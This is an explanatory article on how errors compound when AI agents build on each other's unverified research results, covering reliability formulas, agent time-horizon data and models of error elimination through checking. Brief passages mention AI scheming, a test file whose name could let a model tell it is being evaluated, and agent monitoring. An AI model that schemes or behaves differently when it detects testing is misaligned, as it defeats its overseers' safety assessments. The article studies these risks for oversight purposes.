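# Error accumulation when automated research builds on its own unverified results

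## What does it mean for automated research to build on unverified results?

An automated research program is a sequence of research tasks, done mostly by AI agents, in which later tasks use the outputs of earlier ones. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code and using the results to choose what to do next. When a later result assumes that an earlier one is true, the earlier result is a premise of the later one. For example, one agent may assemble a dataset, another may train a model on it, and a third may report what the model can do. If the dataset has a fault that nobody notices, the report can be false even if the other two agents make no mistakes. Any work that builds on the report then starts from a false claim. Error accumulation is the growth in the number of such false results as the program continues.

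Human scientists also rely on findings they have not checked, and no field could progress if researchers had to re-derive every result they cited. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that science has mostly advanced anyway through iteration, in which researchers build on a hypothesis, run into its failures and revise it. That correction takes time and requires someone to run into the failure. An automated program can use a result as soon as an agent writes it down, and the agent that uses it may be a copy of the one that produced it, with the same weights and blind spots.

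### How much research AI does now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The post reports how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It rates AI's involvement on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4, at which a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any measured area. About 30,000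 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of that acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain, as CNA's *Anthropic's models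 improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. Much of the gain came from human researchers who used the models as assistants. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

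Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as writing that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future". Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

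A rating of AL4 records who did the work, but not how many of the intermediate results anyone checked. The more of a task an agent completes before its supervisor next looks at the work, the more of its own results it will have used. Anthropic passes every agent action through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, and a second system sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. But Mint says this monitoring is meant to catch threats, so an honest mistake in a dataset would presumably pass. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect real-world automation or show whether human oversight can keep pace with it.

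### How an output becomes a premise

The most direct way for an agent to build on an unverified result is through its context, the text a language model works from as it produces its next words. A guess that the agent wrote at step 3 is still there at step 30, in the same plain text as everything it has read since. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of observing, planning from context and memory, acting, and updating its internal state, in which a failure can start at any point and grow over later rounds. One of its seven categories of failure is "history error accumulation", meaning mistakes that compound across earlier steps. The study covers more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. None of these tasks is research, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to automated research than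 the failure rates are.

Agents have limited context, so they save conclusions in memory files for later sessions. These notes are short. "The probe did well on 200 examples from one topic" can shrink to "the probe is accurate", and the next agent can't tell what was left out. Notes also become outdated. Wang and colleagues list the case of a database agent that keeps writing queries from an old record of the table structure after the columns have been renamed. Some of its queries are invalid and stop the work, but others run and silently return wrong results, which the next step then uses.

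Code and datasets spread further because many tasks can load the same file. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and saves it as scheming_test.py. The file name may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Every later result that uses the file then has the same leak, and a reviewer checking the code for ordinary bugs may miss it.

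Research findings rest on the premise that the evaluation metric measures the right thing. This premise is seldom stated, even though the metric determines which findings look like successes. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which humans set the targets and agents optimise against them. They expect agents to propose the metrics too at a later stage. If such a metric is faulty, agents that optimise against it can report a series of improvements that are correctly computed but may not be real.

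Written reports bring results to agents and people who never saw the underlying work. In the same sketch, many copies of a model called Agent N work with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next model, Agent N+1, is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Anyone who trusts a finding by Agent N+1 is therefore assuming that the earlier report's conclusion about Agent N+1 was right.

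### The terms, in an invented example

Suppose that a group of agents wants to find out whether a certain language model is honest. The case and all its numbers are invented. The agents arrive at six results:

- **R1.** A dataset holds 10,000 of the model's answers, each with a label, "deceptive" or "not deceptive". The labels are correct.
- **R2.** A probe trained on this dataset is accurate. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to tell whether an answer is deceptive.)
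- **R3.** The probe also works on new topics.
- **R4.** Training the model against the probe, with a penalty for each answer that the probe flags, reduces deception.
- **R5.** The model passes a separate behavioural test, which makes no use of R1.
- **R6.** The model is honest.

R2 needs R1, R3 needs R2, and R4 needs R3. R6 has two supports, R4 and R5, and the agents regard either one as sufficient. A dependency graph is a diagram of results in which an arrow runs from each premise to every result that relies on it:

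R1 → R2 → R3 → R4 → R6 ← R5

The dependency depth of a result is the number of links in the longest chain of premises beneath it. R1 and R5 have depth 0, R4 has depth 3, and R6 has depth 4, even though R5 is only one link away from it. The arrows don't show that either R4 or R5 is enough by itself to support R6, so a useful graph has to record that too. The graph also contains only the premises that somebody thought to write down.

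A primary error is a mistake made in deriving a result. An inherited error is a result that is wrong because it relies on a false premise, even though its derivation is sound. A reviewer can therefore check every line of that derivation without finding a mistake.

Verifying a result means checking it beyond the work that produced it. Another agent can rerun the code, a person can read the argument, a proof checker can test each step of a formal proof, or a new experiment can test the same question on different data. A result is unverified if a later task uses it before any such check.

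A check can catch only errors introduced after the point where it starts. Rerunning the code for R3 would confirm that the probe gets the score the agent reported, but it would not test R1. AI systems have become good at reruns. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Reruns can catch a miscalculated average, but they cannot catch false labels because they start from the same labels.

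Some results are also inherently harder to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper implies, where reasonable experts may differ. Scoring the probe on a fixed dataset is a crisp task, while deciding whether R4 and R5 justify the word "honest" is a fuzzy one. Steps that look crisp also involve fuzzy judgments, since an agent that tests for deception has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an unclear transcript.

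### Three ways to reach a false picture

**An error passes down a chain.** Suppose R1 is false because the labelling agent marked answers as deceptive whenever the model hedged ("I am not certain, but…"). The probe learns to detect hedging. It agrees with the labels 96% of the time on held-out data, because those labels have the same fault. For R3, an agent collects answers on new topics and labels them by the same rule, and the probe scores 93%. For R4, another agent trains the model against the probe, and the share of flagged answers drops from 18% to 2%. These results all look good, but the model has learned to stop admitting doubt. It may lie as often as before, and it now states its guesses as facts.

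One primary error has produced three inherited ones, in R2, R3 and R4. R6 may still be true, but only R5 now supports it, so the agents should be no more confident in R6 than that one test warrants. If they still count R4 as evidence, they will be overconfident. Errors in a chain of results show up only where the chain is checked against outside evidence, and the agents had chances to make such checks. If the agent working on R3 had asked people to label the new answers afresh, the probe would probably have done badly, and somebody might have gone back to R1.

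A later result can be true even if it rests on a false premise, though the false premise takes away the reason for believing it. If the labelling agent had got 3% of the labels wrong at random, R1 would still be false as stated, but the probe might well have learned to detect deception. But even a small error rate per step compounds as the program gets longer, because each added step is another place where a primary error can occur.

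**Many branches share one error.** Suppose two more groups of agents load the R1 dataset. One trains a classifier that reads only the text of the answers, and the other estimates how often the model deceives people who ask medical questions. Both results agree with the probe. The agreement comes from the shared labels, but to someone reading the three reports it looks like confirmation by three methods. This can happen without a long chain, since each of the three results sits one link above R1. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Errors can also be correlated with no arrow in the graph to show it, because agents that share weights and training data may each make the same mistake separately and then cite one another.

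**Agents combine sound results with too much confidence.** Suppose instead that R1 is true and every derivation is sound. The agents fairly estimate a 10% chance that R4 is misleading and a 10% chance that R5 is. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both results mislead is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and R6 looks very safe. But both risks may depend entirely on whether the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Then R4 and R5 mislead together or not at all, and the chance that both mislead is 10%, ten times what the agents reported.

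Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure, to distinguish it from an output-level failure, in which an individual research output is wrong. Much of their argument about safety assessments depends on aggregation-level failures. Verifying R4 and R5 separately would not reveal the mistake, since each is correct up to its stated uncertainty. The mistake is in the multiplication, and to catch it someone has to ask what the two results have in common.

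## How quickly do errors compound along a chain of results?

Suppose that each result in a chain relies on the one before it, and that an agent working from correct premises makes a primary error with probability e. The first result is correct with probability 1 − e. The second is correct if the first one is and the agent makes no new error, which has probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). All n results are correct with probability

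(1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 2% per step, a ten-step chain is entirely correct 82% of the time and a 50-step chain 36% of the time. Failure becomes more likely than success at step 35. For a small error rate e, this happens after about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of chain that an agent can complete without error half the time. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces the worry about compounding errors back to David Hume and notes that, with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not.

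The damage is also large when measured by the number of bad results, rather than by whether the chain contains any error. Agents working through 50 steps with a 2% error rate per step make one primary error on average. If nobody repairs an error, every later result inherits it, and an average of 19 of the 50 results are wrong or unsupported.

An agent could restart from the beginning after each failure, if someone can recognise a correct chain. Getting a correct chain this way takes about three runs on average for 50 steps, but about 24,000 for 500. In long programs, this is a strong reason to keep intermediate results and check each one before using it in the next step.

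### What a check at each step achieves

If 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, a check that catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct result removes 16 of the 20. It passes 984 results, of which 4, or about 0.4%, are wrong. If an agent redoes each rejected step until a result passes, a 50-step chain is entirely correct with probability (980/984)^50, or about 82%.

Most of that gain depends on redoing the rejected steps. If the program stopped at the first rejection, it would still finish with 50 correct results only 36% of the time. The check would halt 55% of runs, and about 8% would finish with an undetected error.

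The accepted-result error rate also depends on how hard the step is. If half of 1,000 attempts at a step are wrong, the same check passes all 500 correct results and 100 of the wrong ones, so one accepted result in six is wrong. One such step adds nearly as much risk as 49 ordinary ones. False alarms also raise the rate. If the check rejected half of the correct results at an ordinary step, the rate there would double to 0.8%.

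Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how low this rate has to be. In the procedure they analyse, a language model uses the last accepted result to generate candidates for the next step, and the first to pass a check becomes the new premise. If the check rejects R candidates in a row, the whole task stops.

Let r be the highest probability, at any step with correct premises, that the check rejects a candidate, and let a be the highest accepted-result error rate at such a step. For a step to go right, some candidate has to pass within R attempts, and that candidate has to be correct. The probability of both is at least (1 − r^R)(1 − a). Over N steps, the chance that every retained result is correct is therefore at least

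[(1 − r^R)(1 − a)]^N

As the number of attempts grows, r^R shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches (1 − a)^N. A program that wants to guarantee reliability 1 − d needs this to be greater than 1 − d, which gives

a < 1 − (1 − d)^(1/N)

For a 50-step chain to fail no more than 5% of the time, fewer than about 0.1% of accepted results can be wrong. This threshold is roughly the permitted failure rate divided by the number of steps, so a chain ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower. The check in the example catches 80% of errors, which leaves an error rate four times too high. It would have to catch about 95%.

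More retries don't lower the error rate of accepted results, because a retry happens only after a rejection. The candidate that finally passes comes from the same model and has passed the same check, whether it was the first attempt or the tenth, so its chance of being wrong is still 4 in 984. Retries only make the program less likely to get stuck. Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps, a check that rejects half of all candidates and an accepted-result error rate of 0.02%. A limit of 12 attempts per step is enough for a reliability above 95.6%, and the program needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. With an accepted-result error rate of 1%, no number of attempts could raise the guaranteed reliability above 37%.

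To lower the error rate, a program has to produce better candidates or check them better. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks in a single attempt. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct for 79.0% of tasks, and a selector that could not see the hidden tests picked a correct one for 76.4%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that extra attempts alone give a selector no information about which candidate is right.

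A second check could supply some of that information. If two checks each caught 80% of errors independently, the error rate among accepted results would fall to 0.08%, low enough for the 50-step chain. But checks by copies of one model may miss the same errors, and so may votes taken at each step.

Liu and colleagues' bound is the worst case among processes that meet their assumptions. It gives the exact reliability of a process that never repairs accepted errors, so a program that repairs some accepted errors could reach 95% with a higher error rate. The analysis also assumes that failed attempts don't affect later ones, but an agent that reads why the check rejected its work might improve, or it might learn which errors the check misses.

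The guarantee is a mathematical result, and the paper's experiments don't test it. They used either pairs of unrelated mathematics problems or arithmetic questions that the models retried from scratch, and neither involved a long chain of dependent results. Applying the guarantee to research would also require carefully defining what counts as a result. If an agent saves its working notes along with a number, checking the number doesn't verify the notes, which the next agent may also rely on.

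### Which assumptions matter most

The product formula assumes that every step has the same error rate. If error rates differ between steps within a chain, the formula overestimates the chance of success for a given average error rate. For example, 49 steps at 1% and one at 51% also average 2%, but the chain succeeds only 30% of the time. If error rates differ between whole chains, the formula underestimates the average success rate. If half of all 50-step chains have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 3%, 41% of them succeed, because going from 2% to 1% raises a chain's chance of success by more than going from 2% to 3% lowers it.

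The proof by Liu and colleagues does not require steps to be independent, only a ceiling on the error rate at each step that starts from correct premises. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a cruder bound, also without assuming independence: the chance of failure is at most the number of steps times the highest error rate per step. For 50 steps at 0.4%, this gives 20%, close to the 18% from the product formula.

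A chain of results fails at the agent's first error, so nothing the agent does afterward can change the probability that the whole chain is correct. If one error makes the next more likely, that affects how much damage follows and can also distort estimates of the per-step error rate, e. An error rate averaged over a whole transcript includes steps that the agent took from false premises, so it may be higher than the rate for steps taken from correct premises.

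The assumption that every error is fatal has a much larger effect. Suppose only a quarter of errors spoil the conclusion, because the others are harmless or a later step corrects them. The effective error rate is then 0.5%, and a 50-step chain reaches a correct conclusion 78% of the time without any check.

How many errors are fatal depends on the kind of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same exponential model as a starting point for studying AI performance on mathematical programming problems. It cautions that solving these problems often depends more on finding one correct mathematical reduction than on completing a long derivation without errors. The length of the work is therefore a poor guide to the risk in such cases.

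### The half-life of an AI agent

METR has the best-known data on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then has agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

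Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a human would need. This is the product formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T)

T, the 50% horizon, therefore works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth.

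For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is 25% of the first, which Ord considered within the margin of error of the half-life model's prediction. The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On its original suite of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or about 9% of the 50% horizon. The half-life model predicts that Opus 4.5 fails on about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it fails on 20%.

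In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, k. When k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and when k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the ratio for Opus 4.5 than constant risk would give.

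This curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty, which makes long chains hard to forecast. Even with 99% reliability at each of 50 steps, only 61% of chains are entirely correct.

### Easy and hard tasks

Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents succeed less often on short tasks, and more often on long ones, than a single half-life predicts. This pattern therefore need not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per hour within each task. Its combined 50% horizon is about 3 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes, or 22% of that, because the hard tasks cause many early failures. At 8 hours the agent still succeeds 36% of the time, almost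 always on the easy tasks, whereas a single half-life of 3 hours would predict 16%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this ambiguity is general for the kind of curve METR fits. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the curve exactly. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 9%, well below that limit. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the risk falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

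Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is a constant c per minute, the chance that two separate runs of a t-minute task both succeed is e^(−ct) × e^(−ct) = e^(−2ct), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task of twice the length. The two chances are also equal on average for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If double successes are rarer than single successes at twice the length, the risk falls during a task, and if they are more common, it rises.

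Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in the original release, including Opus 4.5, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising risk. The result was weaker in the newer release, where three of the five models with enough such pairs showed a rise. When the analysis used all pairs but only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a rise.

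A rising risk would be consistent with compounding errors, but it could also occur because tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao reports checking the proofs.

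Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of METR's newer suite. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon is near the top of that range, where a small change in the success rate can shift the horizon a long way, so the 9% ratio is probably less precise than it looks.

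These explanations lead to very different forecasts for a research program. Opus 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task that takes a person 27 minutes. If the outcomes are independent, it completes ten such tasks with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. On METR's curve, it has about a 50% chance of completing a single 270-minute task, which takes a person as long as all ten. The long task may be of an easy kind throughout, and the agent can notice and fix its own mistakes as it works. When agents hand finished results to one another, the ten separate tasks are probably the better comparison, unless a later agent gets a sign that an earlier result was wrong.

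There is no accepted theory for choosing which forecast to use. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on those tasks.

### When a claim has several routes of support

Many results are supported by more than one chain of reasoning. Suppose a claim follows from either of two separate arguments, each 25 steps long, with an error rate of 2% per step. Each argument fails about 40% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail only 16% of the time, so the claim has at least one sound argument in 84% of cases. A single chain of all 50 steps would be sound in only 36% of cases.

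Viteri and DeDeo use this idea to explain how mathematicians can be confident in long proofs despite making mistakes. They turned 48 computer-assisted proofs into networks in which each node is a claim and each link joins a claim to one it relies on. They added four works written for human readers, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most claims rely on only a few others, but some support hundreds of times more claims than average.

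In Viteri and DeDeo's model, a reader believes or doubts each claim according to what the reader currently thinks of neighbouring claims. A claim gains credibility from its premises and from any plausible conclusions it leads to. The influence of one claim on another shrinks exponentially along any single route, but the number of routes between them can grow exponentially with distance. Once the error rate per step is low enough for the growth in routes to balance the decay, confidence jumps sharply across the whole network. They call this jump an epistemic phase transition, and it can't happen in a simple chain.

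The simulated readers began with a mild bias towards belief, 75% in the simulations shown in detail. At an error rate of 1% per step, average belief in the final theorem was above 99% for 38 of the 52 works and above 99.9% for 23. It was lower where the network had fewer links, at 94% for Wiles's proof, whose text doesn't mention every use of a common lemma, and 91% for Spinoza's *Ethics*, the one philosophical work in the set.

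Doubt can spread through the same links as easily as belief. A reader can also end up believing one part of a proof and doubting another. This problem is smaller when claims form groups with close links inside each group and few links between groups, because a reader can become confident in one group before resolving the others. Trusting a plausible conclusion too much can lower confidence overall, because belief in the premises then depends mostly on belief in the conclusion, and even good axioms can't overcome a doubt about it.

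The model describes what readers come to believe, and Viteri and DeDeo point out that readers might become confident in a false theorem just as suddenly if it led to enough reasonable conclusions. They could not test whether false theorems have a different structure because they had no collection of invalid proofs.

In an automated research program, many of these extra routes depend on the same heavily used claims, so an error in one of them, as with the mislabelled dataset R1, can break many routes at once. Suppose the two 25-step arguments in the earlier example share their first 20 steps. An error in the shared steps breaks both arguments, so the chance that at least one is sound drops from 84% to 66%. An agent that counted the arguments as independent would still report 84%.

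## How much checking keeps errors from spreading through a growing body of results?

An error in a heavily used result can break many later ones, but every new use is also a chance to find it. An agent that builds on a result can check the earlier work it relies on and withdraw anything it finds to be wrong. The cumulative knowledge process is a mathematical model of how errors spread this way and how checks remove them. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, credit the model to Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer, Mossel and Sudan and extend it to more realistic cases. The model's motivating examples are scientific papers that cite one another and code libraries that call one another.

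### How the model works

In the basic version, every new result relies on exactly one earlier result, its parent, so the dependency graph is a tree. A researcher who adds a result picks its parent at random from the results that nobody has withdrawn, with probability proportional to one plus the number of remaining results that build directly on it. Results that others have built on more often are therefore more likely to be chosen again, a pattern called preferential attachment.

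The new result contains a primary error with probability ε. With probability p, the researcher then checks the new result and its ancestors up to k links back. If the check reaches a result that contains a primary error or has already been withdrawn, the researcher withdraws that result, the new result and everything on the path between them. Nobody can build on a withdrawn result, but results on other branches stay in use, even if they rely on the same error.

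In a small tree of five results, B builds on A, C and E build on B, and D builds on C. A contains an error and the other four derivations are sound, so all five results are false. Each result's weight is one plus the number of results built directly on it, so B has a weight of 3. The five weights add up to 9, so the next researcher picks B one time in three and D one time in nine.

Suppose checks go two links back. A researcher adds F on top of D and checks D and C. Their derivations are sound, and the check misses the error in A, which is four links back. F joins the tree and inherits the error. Another researcher adds G on top of B, and this check covers B and A and finds the error. The researcher withdraws A, B and G.

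C, D, E and F are all false but remain in use. C, D and F now form one chain (C → D → F), and E is separate. A later check can reveal that C has lost its support only by reaching B, which everyone can see is withdrawn. If checks go back two links, they will reach B only if somebody builds directly on C. If the researcher who added F had checked four links back, that one check would have removed A, B, C, D and F, leaving only E.

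The model assumes that nobody withdraws C and E when B is withdrawn. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption for human science. They argue that a person who finds an error may tell the author and a few others but has no time to contact everyone whose work relies on it, and that no central agency does so. An automated program that recorded which results depend on which could do better than the model assumes.

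### When errors die out

The main theorems concern a single error. The tree starts with one false result and nobody makes a new mistake, so every later result is false because it builds, directly or indirectly, on the first. The error dies out if researchers eventually withdraw all of these results.

- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the error dies out with probability 1.
- If p is at most 1/4, the error has a positive probability of surviving for ever, however deep the checks go.
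- If k is 2, the error can survive for ever at every p below 1.

The theorems don't settle what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7, or whether a depth of 3 or 4 can ever be enough. Readers found mistakes in earlier versions of the proofs, and the depth of 5 comes from the corrected version.

The proof that errors die out tracks W, the total weight of the false results still in use in a piece of the tree. Each of these results has weight (1 + its number of children still in use) × 2^d, where d is its distance from the top of the piece. Let D be the same total without the factors of 2^d. A new result attached to a parent at distance d adds at most 2^(d+1) to W for itself and 2^d for its parent's extra child, or 3 × 2^d in total. Because researchers favour parents with many children, the average increase in W is at most 3W/D.

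A successful check removes the top of the piece. Every result that survives then sits at least one link closer to the top of whatever piece it belongs to, so its weight at least halves. In a piece with k or more results, a new result lands close enough to the top for a check to succeed with probability at least (2k − 3)/D. The expected change in W at each step is therefore less than

(W/D) × [3 − p(2k − 3)/2]

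The bracket is zero or negative when p(2k − 3) is at least 6, so for k = 5, p must be at least 6/7. W can't fall below zero, and it changes by at least 1 at every step until it reaches zero. If it also tends to fall, it can only settle at zero.

Every check succeeds in pieces with fewer than k results, but in the proof the checking frequency p must still be at least 6/7 for checking to outpace the growth of these pieces. Checking more than five links deep therefore doesn't lower the required frequency, at least by this argument.

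Shallow checks fail because of results like C in the example, which have lost their parent and have only one child. A two-link check exposes such a result only if somebody builds directly on it, but as the tree beneath it grows, new work goes there instead. The chance that nobody has built on it again after t more steps falls only about as fast as 1/t, so slowly that the average size of the tree at discovery is infinite. By then the tree contains many more results with a single child, each of which can restart the process.

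Rare checks fail for a different reason. Even a check of unlimited depth withdraws only one path and leaves the side branches in place. More than half of new results attach to a parent that already has a child, and each of these creates a new branch end unless a check removes it. The combined number of branch ends and separate pieces grows by more than 1/2 − 2p per new result on average, so it keeps growing on average for any p up to 1/4.

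### Errors that survive but stay small

A program that checks only one result in five can't rely on the first theorem, but it may still be able to limit how far an error spreads. If p is at least 12/(2k − 3), the largest connected group of undiscovered false results very probably grows no faster than t^0.55, where t is the number of results added. At p = 0.2, checks must go back at least 32 links to meet this condition. The error may persist forever, but when the tree grows a hundredfold, the bound on the largest group of undiscovered false results grows only about thirteenfold.

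The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. The detailed version of the bound, which covers p up to 1/6, multiplies t^0.55 by a constant that grows with depth. At p = 1/6 and the required depth of 38, the constant is about 65 million, so the bound is smaller than the tree only after about 10^17 results. The real pieces may be far smaller than the tree, but the proof can't guarantee that for a program of any realistic size.

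The bound also applies to each piece separately. At p = 0.2, if the error survives, the count of branch ends and pieces grows by more than 0.1 per step. On average, then, at least one false result remains undiscovered for every ten results that researchers build on the error or its descendants. These false results are spread over many pieces, so no single discovery exposes most of them.

### New errors, several parents and imperfect checks

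In the general model, new primary errors keep occurring at rate ε. For any ε below 1, sufficiently frequent and deep checks ensure that researchers eventually withdraw everything that rests on any given error. Researchers also need to know how many false results are in use at a given moment. Brandenberger and colleagues show that, with preferential attachment, the expected number of undetected false results is at most ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) times the expected number of true ones.

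With an error rate of 2%, a p of 0.9 and checks five links deep, the bound is about one false result for every 490 true ones. In an unchecked 50-step chain with the same error rate, 19 of the 50 results were wrong or unsupported on average. Most of the improvement comes from researchers finding mistakes in their own new results, which the checks include. About 0.2% of new results contain an error that escapes the check on entry. This is almost exactly the share of false results that the bound allows, so inherited errors add very little.

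At the other extreme, errors can survive whenever p is less than ε. The argument tracks the number of places where falsehood starts, which are results with a primary error and results with a withdrawn parent. A new result below an existing error raises this count by one if it contains an error of its own and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − p). A sound new result with a successful check lowers the count by at most one, with probability at most p(1 − ε). The difference is ε − p, so the count tends to grow when p is smaller than ε, whatever the depth of the checks. Keeping p at or above ε requires little checking if 2% of results are wrong. For steps where half of all attempts fail, a program that checks fewer than half of its results can't be sure of containing the errors.

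Brandenberger and colleagues also let a result have several parents, all of which must be true for it to be true. Errors can then spread in more ways, but a check also has more routes back to them. In the single-error model with preferential attachment, they find that if p is high enough, a depth of 3 is enough with at least two parents per result, and a depth of 2 with at least three. Their paper appeared before the corrected proof for the basic model and gives a depth of 4 for one parent, so these depths may also need to increase by one link. The one-link difference may partly come from how depth is counted, since a check in their model also detects whether the last result it reaches has a withdrawn parent.

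The elimination theorem does not require preferential attachment either. It also holds if researchers choose which results to build on uniformly at random, and for many rules in between. The theorem fails if a result's relative chance of being chosen grows as fast as the cube of the number of results that already use it, and the error can then survive at any checking frequency below 1.

Some contributors may also insert false results on purpose and choose where to attach them. The paper's formula can be applied to a case with one parent per ordinary result, an error rate of 2%, a p of 0.9 and a depth of 5. In that case, elimination is still certain if an adversary controls up to about 4.5% of additions and can cite one earlier result each time. The limit falls to about 3.5% if the adversary can cite two.

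In these proofs, a check that misses some errors is equivalent to a perfect check run less often. If it catches each error with probability s, then p × s has to reach the threshold that p alone had to reach for a perfect check. The check in the earlier chain example caught 80% of errors, so even if agents ran it on every new result, the product would be 0.8, just short of the 6/7 threshold. Errors might still die out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

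Brandenberger and colleagues used simulations to explore the gap, running 20 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each setting, each starting from a chain of 25 false results. From these trials, they conjecture that a sharp boundary separates the settings where errors survive from those where they are eliminated, and that extra parents make elimination easier. For the single-error model with one parent per result, they also prove that if errors are certain to be eliminated, more frequent or deeper checks never make their survival possible. This is not obvious, because each successful check breaks the tree into pieces that then grow separately.

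### How well the model fits AI research

In automated research, agents reuse the same datasets and code, so a few results support a large share of the work. The model captures this well, but other assumptions are harder to defend.

Checks in the model never reject a true result, but real checkers sometimes do, and deeper checks give them more chances to. If a checker wrongly and independently rejects 5% of the sound results it examines, a five-link check of sound work has a 23% chance of rejecting something, and a 32-link check has an 81% chance. Each false alarm withdraws a whole path of good results, so a research program that applied the theorems with such a checker might discard most of what it had learned.

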